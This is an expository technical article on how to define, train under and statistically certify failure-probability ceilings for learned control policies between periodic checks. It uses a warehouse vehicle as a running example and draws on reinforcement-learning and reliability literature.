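# Bounding the failure probability of learned control policies between periodic checks

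## What a failure-probability ceiling states, and for what period

A control policy is a rule that chooses a machine's next action from what the machine observes. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, but increasingly they train them from recorded examples or by trial and error in a simulator. The result is a neural network whose future behaviour nobody can predict just by inspecting it. Such a policy will sometimes fail. The usual response is to set a ceiling on the failure probability and check at fixed intervals that the system stays under it, an approach that aviation and the process industries developed earlier for ordinary equipment.

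Suppose a learned policy controls a vehicle that moves pallets around a warehouse. The vehicle makes 200 trips a day and its operator checks it every 30 days, so it makes 6,000 trips between checks. A ceiling of one failure in 10,000 trips would still allow an average of 0.6 failures over those 6,000 trips. If the vehicle passes today's check, the operator knows little about the next 6,000 trips until someone defines what counts as a failure, which probability the ceiling limits, and what the operator examined.

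### Policies, states and episodes

Most of the literature models the vehicle and its warehouse together as a Markov decision process. At each step the policy picks an action a based on the current state x, and the next state is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on x and a, written P(· | x, a) in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025). The policy either computes the action as a function of the state, a = π(x), or draws it from a distribution, π(· | x). For the vehicle, x includes its position, speed and load, and the people nearby, and a is a steering and braking command. The randomness comes from wet patches, badly stacked pallets and pedestrians.

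Under this definition, the state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future. That includes brake wear and a bent upright in one of the racks, whether or not any sensor reports them. The policy, however, acts only on what the sensors report.

Farahmand notes that a run can stop after a fixed number of steps, stop when the system reaches a certain region, or go on forever. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, which for the vehicle is one trip. Testers work in episodes, but the interval is a single stretch of 6,000 trips, and the brakes are not replaced between them.

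### What counts as a failure

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot see, count an episode as a failure if either of two things happens:

F equals 1 if the policy does not finish the task or if c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T > d, and 0 otherwise.

Here c_t is the safety cost at step t, such as a penalty for entering a forbidden zone, and d is a budget the buyer sets. The "or" matters because a policy that ends every episode immediately is useless but breaks no safety limit, so it would pass the safety test if the definitions were separate.

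Their experiments show how much a policy's failure rate depends on counting both unfinished episodes and broken safety limits. They ran each of several trained policies for 10,000 episodes, some of them on a task in which a simulated car must reach a goal. A policy trained by PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, finished every episode but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of them. A version that was also penalized for safety costs during training broke the limit about a fifth as often, in 3.7% of episodes, but it left 10.1% unfinished, and its combined failure rate was 13.7%. For a third policy, the upper bounds, which allow for sampling error, were 1.95% for unfinished episodes and 3.41% for broken limits. Both are below a 5% ceiling, but the bound on the combined rate was 5.10%, so the policy did not meet the ceiling.

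This definition counts both a vehicle that stalls in an aisle and one that hits someone as failures, though the second is far more serious. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, also defines failure broadly, as covering both loss of function and malfunction, but it grades the consequences from minor to catastrophic and requires the more serious ones to be rarer. It makes sense for the warehouse to count both events when deciding whether the vehicle does its job, and to set a separate, much lower ceiling for collisions.

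Even when the ceiling is well defined, an optimiser can exploit it by choosing a policy that fails as often as permitted if failing improves the objective. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using as little energy as possible. The standard method produced a policy that sometimes "gives up" on the delivery, because abandoning a run saves energy.

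### Failures that end the run, and faults that outlast it

Schmid and colleagues also separate violations that a system can undo from those it cannot. An office that warms to 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C can cool down again. They model an irreversible violation, such as an aeroplane crash, as an absorbing state, one that the system never leaves. The operator at least knows the date and time of such a failure, because it ends the trip.

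Other failures go unnoticed. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied episodes that a robot logs as successes although the outcome was wrong. Bedi disturbed the objects in two simulated two-armed tasks, kept 500 episodes per task that the robot's own check had flagged as successful, and checked them against the true positions of the objects. The robot had failed in 238 of the 500 cube transfers and 159 of the 500 peg insertions. Those rates come from deliberate disturbance and a crude success check, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in the field. But the difficulty of identifying false successes afterwards does carry over. On the insertions, a detector that used only the motion of the robot's joints found 65% of them, which Bedi considers optimistic because the simulator had no sensor noise. A detector that used camera images found 94%. An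 operator who estimates the failure rate from the vehicle's own logs may count only the failures the vehicle can detect.

A hidden fault is a condition rather than an event. The system has become unsafe, and nobody will know until a check or an accident reveals it. The FAA calls this a latent failure. In warehouses, for example, forklifts strike storage racks, and these collisions may go unreported, according to *9 steps to take after a racking incident* from WSPS, a Canadian workplace-safety organisation. MHW Magazine's *Racking collapse tragedy prompts safety warning* points out that even fairly minor impacts can weaken a rack over time and make collapse more likely if nobody finds and repairs the damage. The vehicle could therefore clip an upright on trip 900 and log a successful delivery, leaving the rack a little more dangerous on each of the remaining 5,100 trips.

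### Three probabilities under one ceiling

"Failure probability at most 1%" can refer to the moment of the check, to an average over the interval, or to the whole interval. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, lecture material on safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, keep the momentary probability and the average apart in their notation. They write PFD(t) for the probability that the equipment is in a failed state at time t, and

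PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt

for its average over a test interval of length τ. The interval risk is something else again: the probability of at least one failure between two checks.

A low probability of failure at a single moment is easy to achieve and of little use by itself. If a mechanic fits new brake pads at every check, the probability of bad brakes an hour later is close to zero, regardless of what happened last month or will happen next month. If a vehicle stalls every day and passers-by restart it, it will almost certainly be running when the inspector arrives.

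The average can mislead in two ways. First, it can be low even when the vehicle is certain to fail before the next check. If the vehicle stalls exactly once in every interval and someone clears the stall in five minutes, it spends 5 of 43,200 minutes in a failed state, about 0.01% of the time. Second, the average can meet the ceiling while the actual probability exceeds it for part of the interval. If the probability of a hidden brake fault climbs steadily from zero after a check to 2% on day 30, the average is 1%, which meets a ceiling of 1.5%, but the actual probability is above 1.5% for the last week.

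Interval risk can look good while the other two look very bad, if the failure it counts is an accident and the underlying fault causes one only in certain situations. Suppose a vehicle's emergency brake has a 20% chance of being dead, and someone steps into the vehicle's path about once in five years. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the frequency of accidents by multiplying the average probability of a failed state by the rate of demands, which here gives roughly 0.3% a month. The figure is low because the vehicle runs in a quiet aisle, where the brake is rarely needed. In a busier aisle, the risk would rise in proportion to the rate of demands, even if the vehicle stayed the same.

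When all three probabilities refer to the same event, and the system starts the interval in working order, interval risk is the most demanding of them. A vehicle can only be in a failed state on day 12 if it failed on or before day 12, so a ceiling on the interval risk also limits the momentary probability and the average. The reverse does not hold. Control theorists know the same divide as that between joint and stagewise chance constraints. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, explain that a stagewise constraint limits the probability of a violation at the next step only, while a joint one covers the entire path. They write the probability of ever leaving the safe set as a sum over first violations, and for the vehicle this becomes

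interval risk = Σ P(trip n is the first to fail), with n running from 1 to 6,000.

Only one trip can be the first to fail, so no trip is counted twice. Limiting each term does not by itself limit the sum, which can still grow with the number of trips.

Training methods commonly discount the future, so that later steps count for less. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that limits on survival at every horizon imply a limit on the discounted average of those survival probabilities. A limit on the average does not imply a limit at every horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trip, everything after trip 500 carries less than 1% of the total weight, so a policy could do very badly on the other 5,500 trips and barely change the average.

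Aviation uses another average, the FAA's average probability per flight hour. It is the number of times a failure is predicted to occur over the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. This is a sound basis for approving a design, but it does not limit the risk of that failure in one old aeroplane during its worst month.

The operator would need the hazard rate, the probability of failure in the next unit of time given survival so far. IEEE's reference page *Hazard Function* gives it as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where f(t) is the probability density of the failure time and F(t) is the probability of having failed by time t. *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, notes that the hazard rate can rise, fall or stay constant. Today's check gives the operator, at best, the rate at the start of the interval, but the interval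 risk depends on the rate over all 30 days.

### What the operator looked at

An operator who runs test episodes watches the whole system do its actual job, with sensors, software and wheels working together, which is an advantage over analysis on paper. GS and colleagues can bound a failure probability only if the episodes are independent and come from one distribution, so they reset the simulator to a fresh state before each. In a warehouse, there is no such reset before trip 4,000. To apply the test result to future trips, the operator has to assume that they will resemble the test trips in surroundings and in wear, and that the policy will not change.

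A failure-probability ceiling based on testing may not hold until the next check. When GS and colleagues added 5% noise to the PPO-trained car's observations, the share of unfinished episodes rose from zero to 70%. A dirty lens might have a similar effect, though they did not test one. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that alters the scene mid-task, compares each run with an otherwise identical run without the change. Across fourteen current policies and eight types of change, the alterations caused substantial failures, and no family of policies was consistently better than the rest. Most benchmarks last only seconds or minutes, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), and reliability on one timescale does not guarantee reliability on another. A robot can handle each task well and still forget skills, drain its battery or lose its network connection over days of work. The policy itself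 may also change between checks. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots whose shared policy keeps learning from its own operation. This improved performance on the tasks tested, but the operator may be running an unchecked policy by the second week.

Inspection of the physical system is the older kind of check. The inspector measures the brake pads, cleans the lens and looks at the racks, and so sees wear that a short series of test trips might miss. Inspection does not show how the policy will react to a pallet left at an odd angle. A measurement of pad thickness also limits the following month's risk only when combined with a model of how fast pads wear. The FAA measures an item's exposure time from when it was last known to be working properly until it is next known to be, so a monthly check that leaves out the emergency brake does not start a new interval for that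 brake. The brake's interval may already be a year old even though the vehicle is checked every month. Aviation regulators address this problem by making some inspections scheduled tasks that the airline must carry out as a condition of the aircraft's approval.

A verifier can check a mathematical certificate without observing the warehouse. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the state that rises as danger nears, together with a proof that its expected growth per step stays within a limit. One can use this per-step limit to derive a bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so a certificate can cover every moment of the interval, which test trips and inspections do not. But the proof is about a model, and Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) stress in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that the model dates from design time and that a change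 in the deployed environment can invalidate the guarantee.

A related type of certificate, which proves that a robot will reach its target, shows how a proof can fail even when the robot still succeeds. At each step the robot moves forward 0.01 units, or slips back by the same amount with probability 1/4. The proof depends on the resulting average gain of 0.005 units per step. If a slope makes slipping even slightly more likely, the proof no longer holds on that stretch, although the robot still reaches its target if the slope is gentle. Similarly, if a warehouse lays a smoother floor in week two, the vehicle may be perfectly safe on it, but the operator no longer has a proof that it is.

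## Training a policy under a limit on failure

An operator can apply a failure ceiling before the first check by making it a condition of training. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, normally searches for the policy that collects the most reward, such as points for each pallet delivered. To limit failures, the designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and searches for the policy with the most reward among those whose cost stays within a limit. Designers can write that limit in several ways, some of which permit far more failures than a reader would expect from the number in the formula.

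### Limits on average cost

The most common form is the expected-cost constraint, which limits the average total cost of a run. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, give a formula that amounts to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ L.

Here c_t is the cost at step t, E is the average over many runs, and L is the limit. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, where 1 means no discounting.

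A limit on average cost is convenient because costs add up from step to step. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) points out that if the designer knows the probabilities with which each action changes the state, finding the best policy under such a limit is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. But an average doesn't show how the cost is spread. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds the warehouse vehicle spends too close to people, and the limit is an average of one second per trip. A vehicle that comes too close for one second on every trip meets the limit, and so does one that keeps its distance on 99 trips and then spends 100 seconds too close on the next.

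For a failure that ends the run, the designer can make the average equal the failure probability. The trick is to charge a cost of 1 once, when the vehicle enters the absorbing failure state, to charge nothing at any other time, and not to discount. The total cost of a run is then 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it does not, so

E[total cost] = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = P(failure).

A limit of 0.001 on this average allows one failure in 1,000 runs. The average equals the failure probability only because each failed run adds exactly 1 to the total. If every step in the failed state added 1, an early failure would add hundreds and a late one almost nothing.

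### What discounting does to the limit

Discounting also makes the equality false, because a failure at step n then counts as γⁿ instead of 1. If a vehicle's controller chooses ten actions a second, a policy that always crashes at step 800 crashes 80 seconds into every trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, that crash counts as only 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.0003, so the policy satisfies a limit of 0.001.

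A discount factor of 0.999 is much better, because the same failure then counts as about 0.45 of a failure, which puts the policy far over the limit. But a policy that crashes at step 800 on one trip in 450 would still pass, although the limit appears to allow only one in 1,000.

If no trip lasts longer than N steps, the designer can convert a discounted limit L into a bound on the failure probability. Every failure adds at least γᴺ to the discounted total, where γ is the discount factor, so the failure probability is at most L/γᴺ. For N = 800 and L = 0.001, the bound is 0.0022 when γ is 0.999. When γ is 0.99, the bound is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

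One of Lu and Yi's test problems has a sharp cut-off of this kind. The system incurs a cost of 1 if it ever visits a bad state, the discount factor is 0.95, and a run counts as a violation if its discounted cost exceeds 0.5. A visit at step 13 has a discounted cost of 0.513 and is a violation, while a visit at step 14 has a discounted cost of 0.488 and is not. The cut-off does little harm in this problem because runs typically end after eight or nine steps, but it would matter a great deal on a long trip.

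The simplest remedy is to discount the reward but not the safety limit. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) did this, though its limit covered only a fixed number of steps.

### The Lagrangian method

Designers of neural-network policies usually cannot solve a linear program, because the state takes too many values to list. They often use the Lagrangian method instead, which turns the limit into a price. Training maximises

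reward − λ × (cost − L),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. In each round, the training program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures its average cost. It then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K × (measured cost − L)),

where K is a step size that the designer chooses. The multiplier therefore rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, but never below zero. Finally the program adjusts the network slightly towards more reward and less cost at the new price, and the next round begins.

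Suppose that rushing earns the vehicle an extra 0.05 points per trip but raises its failure probability by 0.002. Rushing is worthwhile as long as the failure penalty λ is below 25. If the policy fails too often, λ rises above 25 and the vehicle slows down. Because λ adjusts in this way, the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

However, the multiplier tends to grow too large. It is a running total of past violations, and Peng and colleagues show why this total falls slowly when the limit is strict. If the policy must be safe in 99.9% of runs and at first is safe in only half, the total grows by 0.499 in one round. Once the policy is perfectly safe, the total shrinks by only 0.001 per round, so undoing that one increase takes 499 rounds without a failure. During those rounds, the penalty for failure is far too high and the vehicle moves very slowly.

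Peng and colleagues borrowed their remedy from industrial controllers. They added a term that responds to the current violation, and they slowed or stopped the running total while the policy was still very unsafe. They tested this on a simulated car that should follow another closely while staying more than 2 metres behind it for 40 steps in a row. The new method met both required probabilities, 90% and 99.9%. The plain Lagrangian method roughly met them too, but it oscillated at 90% and earned less reward.

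Strict limits also make the failure rate hard to measure. With a limit of 0.001 and batches of 1,000 episodes, a policy that fails twice as often as allowed has no failures in about 13.5% of batches. After those batches, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

### Limits per step and limits on the whole run

A chance constraint limits a probability instead of an average. With a cost budget d for the run and an allowed violation probability δ, it reads

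P(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T > d) ≤ δ.

The chance constraint distinguishes between the two vehicles, even though their averages are the same. With a budget of 10 seconds and δ = 0.001, the vehicle that comes too close for one second on every trip satisfies the constraint. The vehicle that comes too close for 100 seconds on one trip in 100 violates it, because it exceeds the budget on 1% of trips. If the only cost is a one-off cost of 1 on entering a failure state, the chance constraint and the undiscounted expected-cost constraint are the same.

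A chance constraint can also apply to each step separately. Suppose a policy's probability of being unsafe at each step is exactly at the limit of 0.001, and a trip has 500 steps. The union bound adds the probabilities of the separate events, so the chance of at least one unsafe step is at most 500 × 0.001, or 50%. If the steps are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. It can be as low as 0.1% if the vehicle enters a forbidden zone at the start of one trip in 1,000 and stays there, but is safe on every other trip.

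A joint constraint avoids this because it covers the whole trip at once. A designer who can only enforce per-step limits, and does not want to assume independence, has to divide the trip's limit by the number of steps. To keep the risk of a 500-step trip at 0.1%, the limit per step must be two in a million. Even then, the 0.1% limit covers only one trip, and a policy that just meets it would fail six times on average in the 6,000 trips between checks.

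*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Carer and Abdin, 2026) trains a policy under a limit whose meaning depends on this distinction. In the simulation, a small spacecraft photographs a navigation satellite from a series of viewpoints, chosen from 100 positions on a sphere of radius 50 metres. It must stay out of a keep-out sphere of radius 30 metres around the satellite. The spacecraft fires its thrusters once per transfer between viewpoints and then coasts. Its position estimate is accurate only to within about half a metre and its thrust is slightly off, so a path planned to stay outside the keep-out sphere may still enter it. One transfer planned along the edge of the keep-out sphere entered it in 62% of simulated runs.

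The policy chooses the next viewpoint. The simulator removes any viewpoint that the spacecraft cannot reach with its fuel, and a multiplier penalises entries into the sphere. The untrained policy entered the sphere on about one transfer in three, compared with a limit of 2%. The multiplier rose to about 0.45, then settled near 0.38. The violation rate fell below 2% after roughly 100,000 of the 300,000 training steps.

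Carer and Abdin call their limit a chance constraint, but it applies to the average share of transfers that enter the sphere. An inspection takes 20 to 30 transfers. The last column below gives the risk of at least one entry per inspection, calculated from their measured rates and the average number of transfers, assuming transfers are independent.

| Planner | Limit per transfer | Measured rate per transfer | Transfers per inspection | Approximate risk per inspection |
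|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 1% | 0.52% | 23.2 | 11% |
| Learned policy | 2% | 0.47% | 24.7 | 11% |
| Learned policy | 5% | 1.90% | 27.7 | 41% |
| Learned policy | 10% | 3.30% | 32.1 | 66% |
| Learned policy | 20% | 13.28% | 32.1 | 99% |
| Fixed 5-metre margin | none | 1.14% | 19.2 | 20% |
| Sampling planner with perfect navigation | 5% | 0.38% | 19.3 | 7% |

The learned policy kept its failure rate under every limit and photographed about 98% of the visible surface each time. At the 2% limit, its rate of entering the sphere per transfer was less than half that of a planner that kept an extra 5 metres away. The learned policy made more transfers, so its advantage per inspection was smaller, with entries in about 11% of inspections against 20% for the planner. It did nearly as well as the sampling planner, which tests every candidate path with simulated errors before each move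 and, in this experiment, was given its true position.

The measured rate did not follow the limit closely. Limits of 1% and 2% produced practically the same behaviour, so the designer could not really control the risk by adjusting the limit at the strict end. An entry is not a collision, since the satellite is only 13 metres across, but an operator would still be badly wrong to read "2%" as the risk of an inspection.

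The 5-metre margin is a crude version of an older method, constraint tightening by backoffs. A backoff is a safety margin added to a constraint during training, so that a policy that slightly exceeds the tightened limit still stays within the real one. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to search for the smallest sufficient margin. They retrained the policy with different margins, ran each version 1,000 times, and computed a statistical lower bound on the probability that a whole run stays within its constraints.

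The test case was a simulated bioreactor in which bacteria make a pigment. Adding margins raised the share of runs that respected the constraints from 51% to 100%, against a target of 99%. In a version where the algorithm had to learn the reactor's behaviour from data, the share rose from 24% to 97%, against a target of 95%. The margins reduced the amount of pigment by about 2% in the first version and 11% in the second.

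### Limits that hold at every moment

Some limits must hold throughout a run and without exception. A vehicle with a flat battery cannot continue on the grounds that it usually has enough charge. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints of this kind, which cap the accumulated cost at every moment:

P(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1,

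where B is the budget and H the number of steps. Costs can be negative, which is how the formula represents refuelling.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle starts with 100 units of charge and needs 120 to reach a charger at the far end of the building, which would give it back 40. The net total for the trip is 80, which is within the budget, but the vehicle stops before it reaches the charger. A chance constraint on the total would accept this plan even with δ = 0. A joint chance constraint on every step would reject it, but would still allow a flat battery with probability δ. An expected-cost constraint would let the vehicle run flat on some trips as long as it used little charge on others. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policies under expected-cost and chance constraints can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrary amount. If the budget is shrunk until the violations stop, the resulting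 policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one available.

The policy also needs the amount of charge already used as an input. Suppose the first half of a trip uses either 30 or 70 units, depending on traffic, and the second half uses 60 if the vehicle drives fast or 30 if it drives slowly. With this input, the policy can choose to drive fast after using 30 units and slowly after using 70. Without it, the policy must always choose to drive slowly, because 70 + 60 is more than the battery holds.

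McMahan and Zhu therefore add the accumulated cost to the state and forbid any action that could break the budget at the next step. Finding the best policy is still hard in general, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case. With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that meets them is hard in the same sense. Rounding the costs makes the problem much easier. Their exact method took about a minute on a problem with 15 steps, while a rounded version that could exceed the budget by up to 10% handled 100 steps in two seconds. A designer who cannot accept any excess can give the rounded method a smaller budget, at some loss of reward.

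Anytime constraints suit resources that the vehicle can meter, such as charge, but are less useful against collisions. If every route carries some chance that a person steps out too late for the vehicle to stop, no policy can meet a limit that must hold with probability 1, and the designer has to go back to a chance constraint.

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) uses "anytime" in another sense, to mean that training can stop at any point and still yield a safe policy. The algorithm starts from a safe policy and, with enough episodes per update, keeps each update safe with high probability. It keeps an expected discounted cost within the limit, so the arithmetic of discounting applies to it as well.

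### Computing the violation probability from the remaining budget

Keeping track of the budget also helps with chance constraints. Whether a run exceeds its budget depends on everything that has happened since the start, so the violation probability is not a sum over steps, as an average cost is. Lu and Yi handle this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d, and each step subtracts that step's discounted cost. The run has permanently failed once the remaining budget drops below zero.

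Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget runs out by a final step H, given that the system is in state s at step h with b left. If the policy takes action a, at a discounted cost of w, then

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − w, h + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 if it has not. A computer can start there and work backwards to the beginning of the run. If an action leads with probability 0.9 to a situation with a 1% chance of violation and with probability 0.1 to one with a 20% chance, the probability before the action is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9%.

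To keep the table of values finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and every cost up. They also set aside part of the budget for the small discounted costs after step H. These steps can raise the computed probability but never lower it, so a policy that passes the rounded test also meets the original constraint.

The recursion needs the transition probabilities P, which the designer usually does not know. Lu and Yi's algorithm draws sample outcomes for every combination of state and action. At each step, it uses the worst transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with those samples. This gives an upper bound on the violation probability, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate. With high probability, the bounds hold for every policy at once, including one that the algorithm chooses using the same data. Without this guarantee, the algorithm would need new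 data for each candidate policy or a correction for the enormous number of candidates.

Their main theorem says how many samples are enough. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

|S| × |A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With that many samples, the algorithm very probably returns a policy that meets the chance constraint. The policy's reward is within ε, plus any error of the optimiser, of the best policy that passes the rounded test with a margin ρ to spare. A second theorem shows that in the worst case no method can do it with substantially fewer.

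The theorem rests on demanding assumptions. There must be a finite list of states, but a vehicle that steers by camera images has too many states to list in practice. The algorithm must be able to sample any action in any state at will, which in practice means using a simulator. Each action can lead to only a limited number of next states, and the designer must know that number. The theorem also requires an optimiser that can find the best certified policy, which is a computationally hard problem.

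A low ceiling on the violation probability also makes the second term larger, because the margin ρ cannot exceed that ceiling and the term grows as ρ shrinks. In their experiments, Lu and Yi allowed violations in 13% and 15% of runs and used a margin of 0.0035. For a ceiling of 0.1%, a designer might want a margin of 0.0001, which would multiply the second term by 1,225.

In the larger experiment, a policy controls a battery in a simulated 14-node power network. The discounted line overload may exceed a set limit in at most 15% of runs. The problem has 176 states, five actions and 145 candidate policies. With up to 1,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the algorithm certified no policy. With 1,500 it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best permissible policy every time. For comparison, Lu and Yi trained a policy under an expected-cost constraint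 strict enough to imply the chance constraint. This method needed 20,000 samples before it returned a policy. Its reward was about 0.2% lower than the certificate method's, but in the small test problem with the bad state, the certificate method earned about 13% more.

The battery experiment also shows that an exact probability of violation can leave out serious overloads, depending on how a violation is defined. With a discount factor of 0.85 and an overload threshold of 0.30, lines that are fine until step 20 and then suffer the maximum overload forever do not count as a violation, because the discounted total is only about 0.26.

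### What remains unproved after training

Most training under a limit produces a policy that met the limit approximately, in the training environment, over the horizon written into the constraint. Lu and Yi's certificates are an exception. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety. When Peng and colleagues varied the settings of their improved method, with a required safety probability of 90%, the average result fell slightly short in six of 13 configurations, the lowest being 88.2%.

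Policies are usually trained in a simulator, and good results there may not carry over to the real system. Carer and Abdin tested their policy in the simulation they had trained it in, with the same simplified orbital mechanics and bell-shaped errors. Peng and colleagues transferred a policy to a real wheeled robot, which got past a moving obstacle in five scenarios, including two in which the obstacle moved to hit or block it. This is encouraging, but a robot that collides in 10% of runs would get through five runs without a collision 59% of the time.

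The horizons are also much shorter than the 30 days between the warehouse's checks, during which brakes wear and floors change. The 40 steps of the car-following test last four seconds, and the robot's constraint covered ten seconds. A policy can satisfy such a constraint and still steer into a situation in which it will crash a few seconds later.

Training under a limit is useful because it can produce a policy worth testing, and proof can come later. In the orbital simulation, a planner that chose at random among reachable viewpoints entered the keep-out sphere on 33% of transfers, so no amount of testing could validly certify it to a 1% limit. The learned policy's rate was about 0.5%, which is low enough for a test to succeed. Designers can widen the margin by training to a stricter limit than the one they need to certify.

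Lu and Yi trained for a violation probability of 12.3%, below the ceiling of 13%, using a version of their method that learns from whole runs and needs no list of transition probabilities. They then tested the chosen policy on 602,267 new runs and accepted it because the estimated violation probability plus a margin for sampling error was 12.8%. The runs had to be new because a policy selected during training for doing well on one set of runs tends to look safer on those runs than it is.

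## Certifying a failure rate from test runs

After training, the operator can freeze the policy, run it on new episodes and count how many fail. The raw count can mislead, because a policy that fails in one episode in 1,000 will complete 1,000 test episodes without a failure 37% of the time. A certificate therefore gives an upper bound on the failure probability, set high enough to allow for a lucky test.

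### Tests without a failure

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of N episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean test would have only a small probability δ:

(1 − p)^N = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/N).

The confidence level is 1 − δ, so δ is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The bound is then about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The warehouse vehicle would need about 3,000 trips without a failure to show that it fails on at most 0.1% of trips.

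The table gives the number of test trips needed at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that one vehicle makes all the failure-free trips at its normal rate of 200 a day.

| Ceiling per trip | Trips needed with no failure | Trips needed with one failure | Duration of the failure-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 473 | 1.5 days |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,742 | 15 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 47,437 | 150 days |
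| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 474,385 | 4.1 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 41 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 410 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 474 million | 4,100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 41,000 years |

For a ceiling of 10⁻³ the test already takes half as long as the 30-day interval.

### Tests with some failures

Clopper and Pearson published the general bound in 1934. If k of the N episodes fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

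Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j) = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j episodes fail. When k = 0, the sum has a single term and reduces to the zero-failure formula. One failure in 3,000 trips gives a bound of 0.16%, and two give 0.21%. For a low ceiling p, the first failure raises the number of episodes needed from 3.0/p to about 4.7/p.

The number of episodes needed rises steeply as the observed failure rate nears the ceiling. GS and colleagues calculated that certifying a 5% ceiling at 90% confidence takes a buyer 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. The last case takes so many because the buyer has to distinguish an observed failure rate of 4.4% from the 5% ceiling.

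The formula also requires the tester to fix N in advance. Suppose an operator plans 2,995 trips, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 4,742 and accept the policy if there are no more failures. A policy whose failure rate is exactly at the ceiling now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but it requires either a correction for the added chances to pass or a method such as an e-process, which allows the tester to check the results at any time.

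Many textbooks use a simpler bound based on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate. This bound is unsafe for rare failures. After a test with no failures, it gives an upper bound of zero, however short the test was. After one failure in 3,000 trips, it gives 0.09%, which would meet a ceiling of 0.1%, although the exact bound is 0.16%. An operator who used it for a 3,000-trip test would accept a policy whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

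### What the confidence level means

A 95% confidence level means that a policy whose failure rate is above the ceiling passes the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that a policy that passed is below the ceiling isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on the failure rates of the policies being tested.

For example, 100 policies take the 2,995-trip test for a ceiling of 0.001. Ten of them fail on one trip in 10,000, and the other 90 have a failure rate just above the ceiling. On average, 7.4 of the ten and 4.5 of the 90 pass, so about 38% of the policies that pass are over the ceiling.

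A strict test can also reject good policies. The ten good policies in the example are ten times safer than the ceiling requires, yet each has a 26% chance of failing at least once and being rejected. To pass nine times in ten, a policy would have to fail on no more than about one trip in 28,000.

### The CORE-RL procedure

The bound so far covers one set of conditions. CORE-RL, a six-step procedure from GS and colleagues (October 2026), repeats the calculation for many sets.

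1. The buyer defines a failure and sets the ceiling, which was 5% per episode in the experiments.
2. The buyer runs the policy in a simulator without any disturbance, and rejects it at once if it cannot meet the ceiling there.
3. The buyer draws up a grid of disturbances. One grid adds random noise to the sensor readings, at 0, 5% or 10% of their range, and does the same to the actions. That makes nine cells.
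4. In each cell, the buyer runs 10,000 episodes, resetting the simulator each time, and counts the failures.
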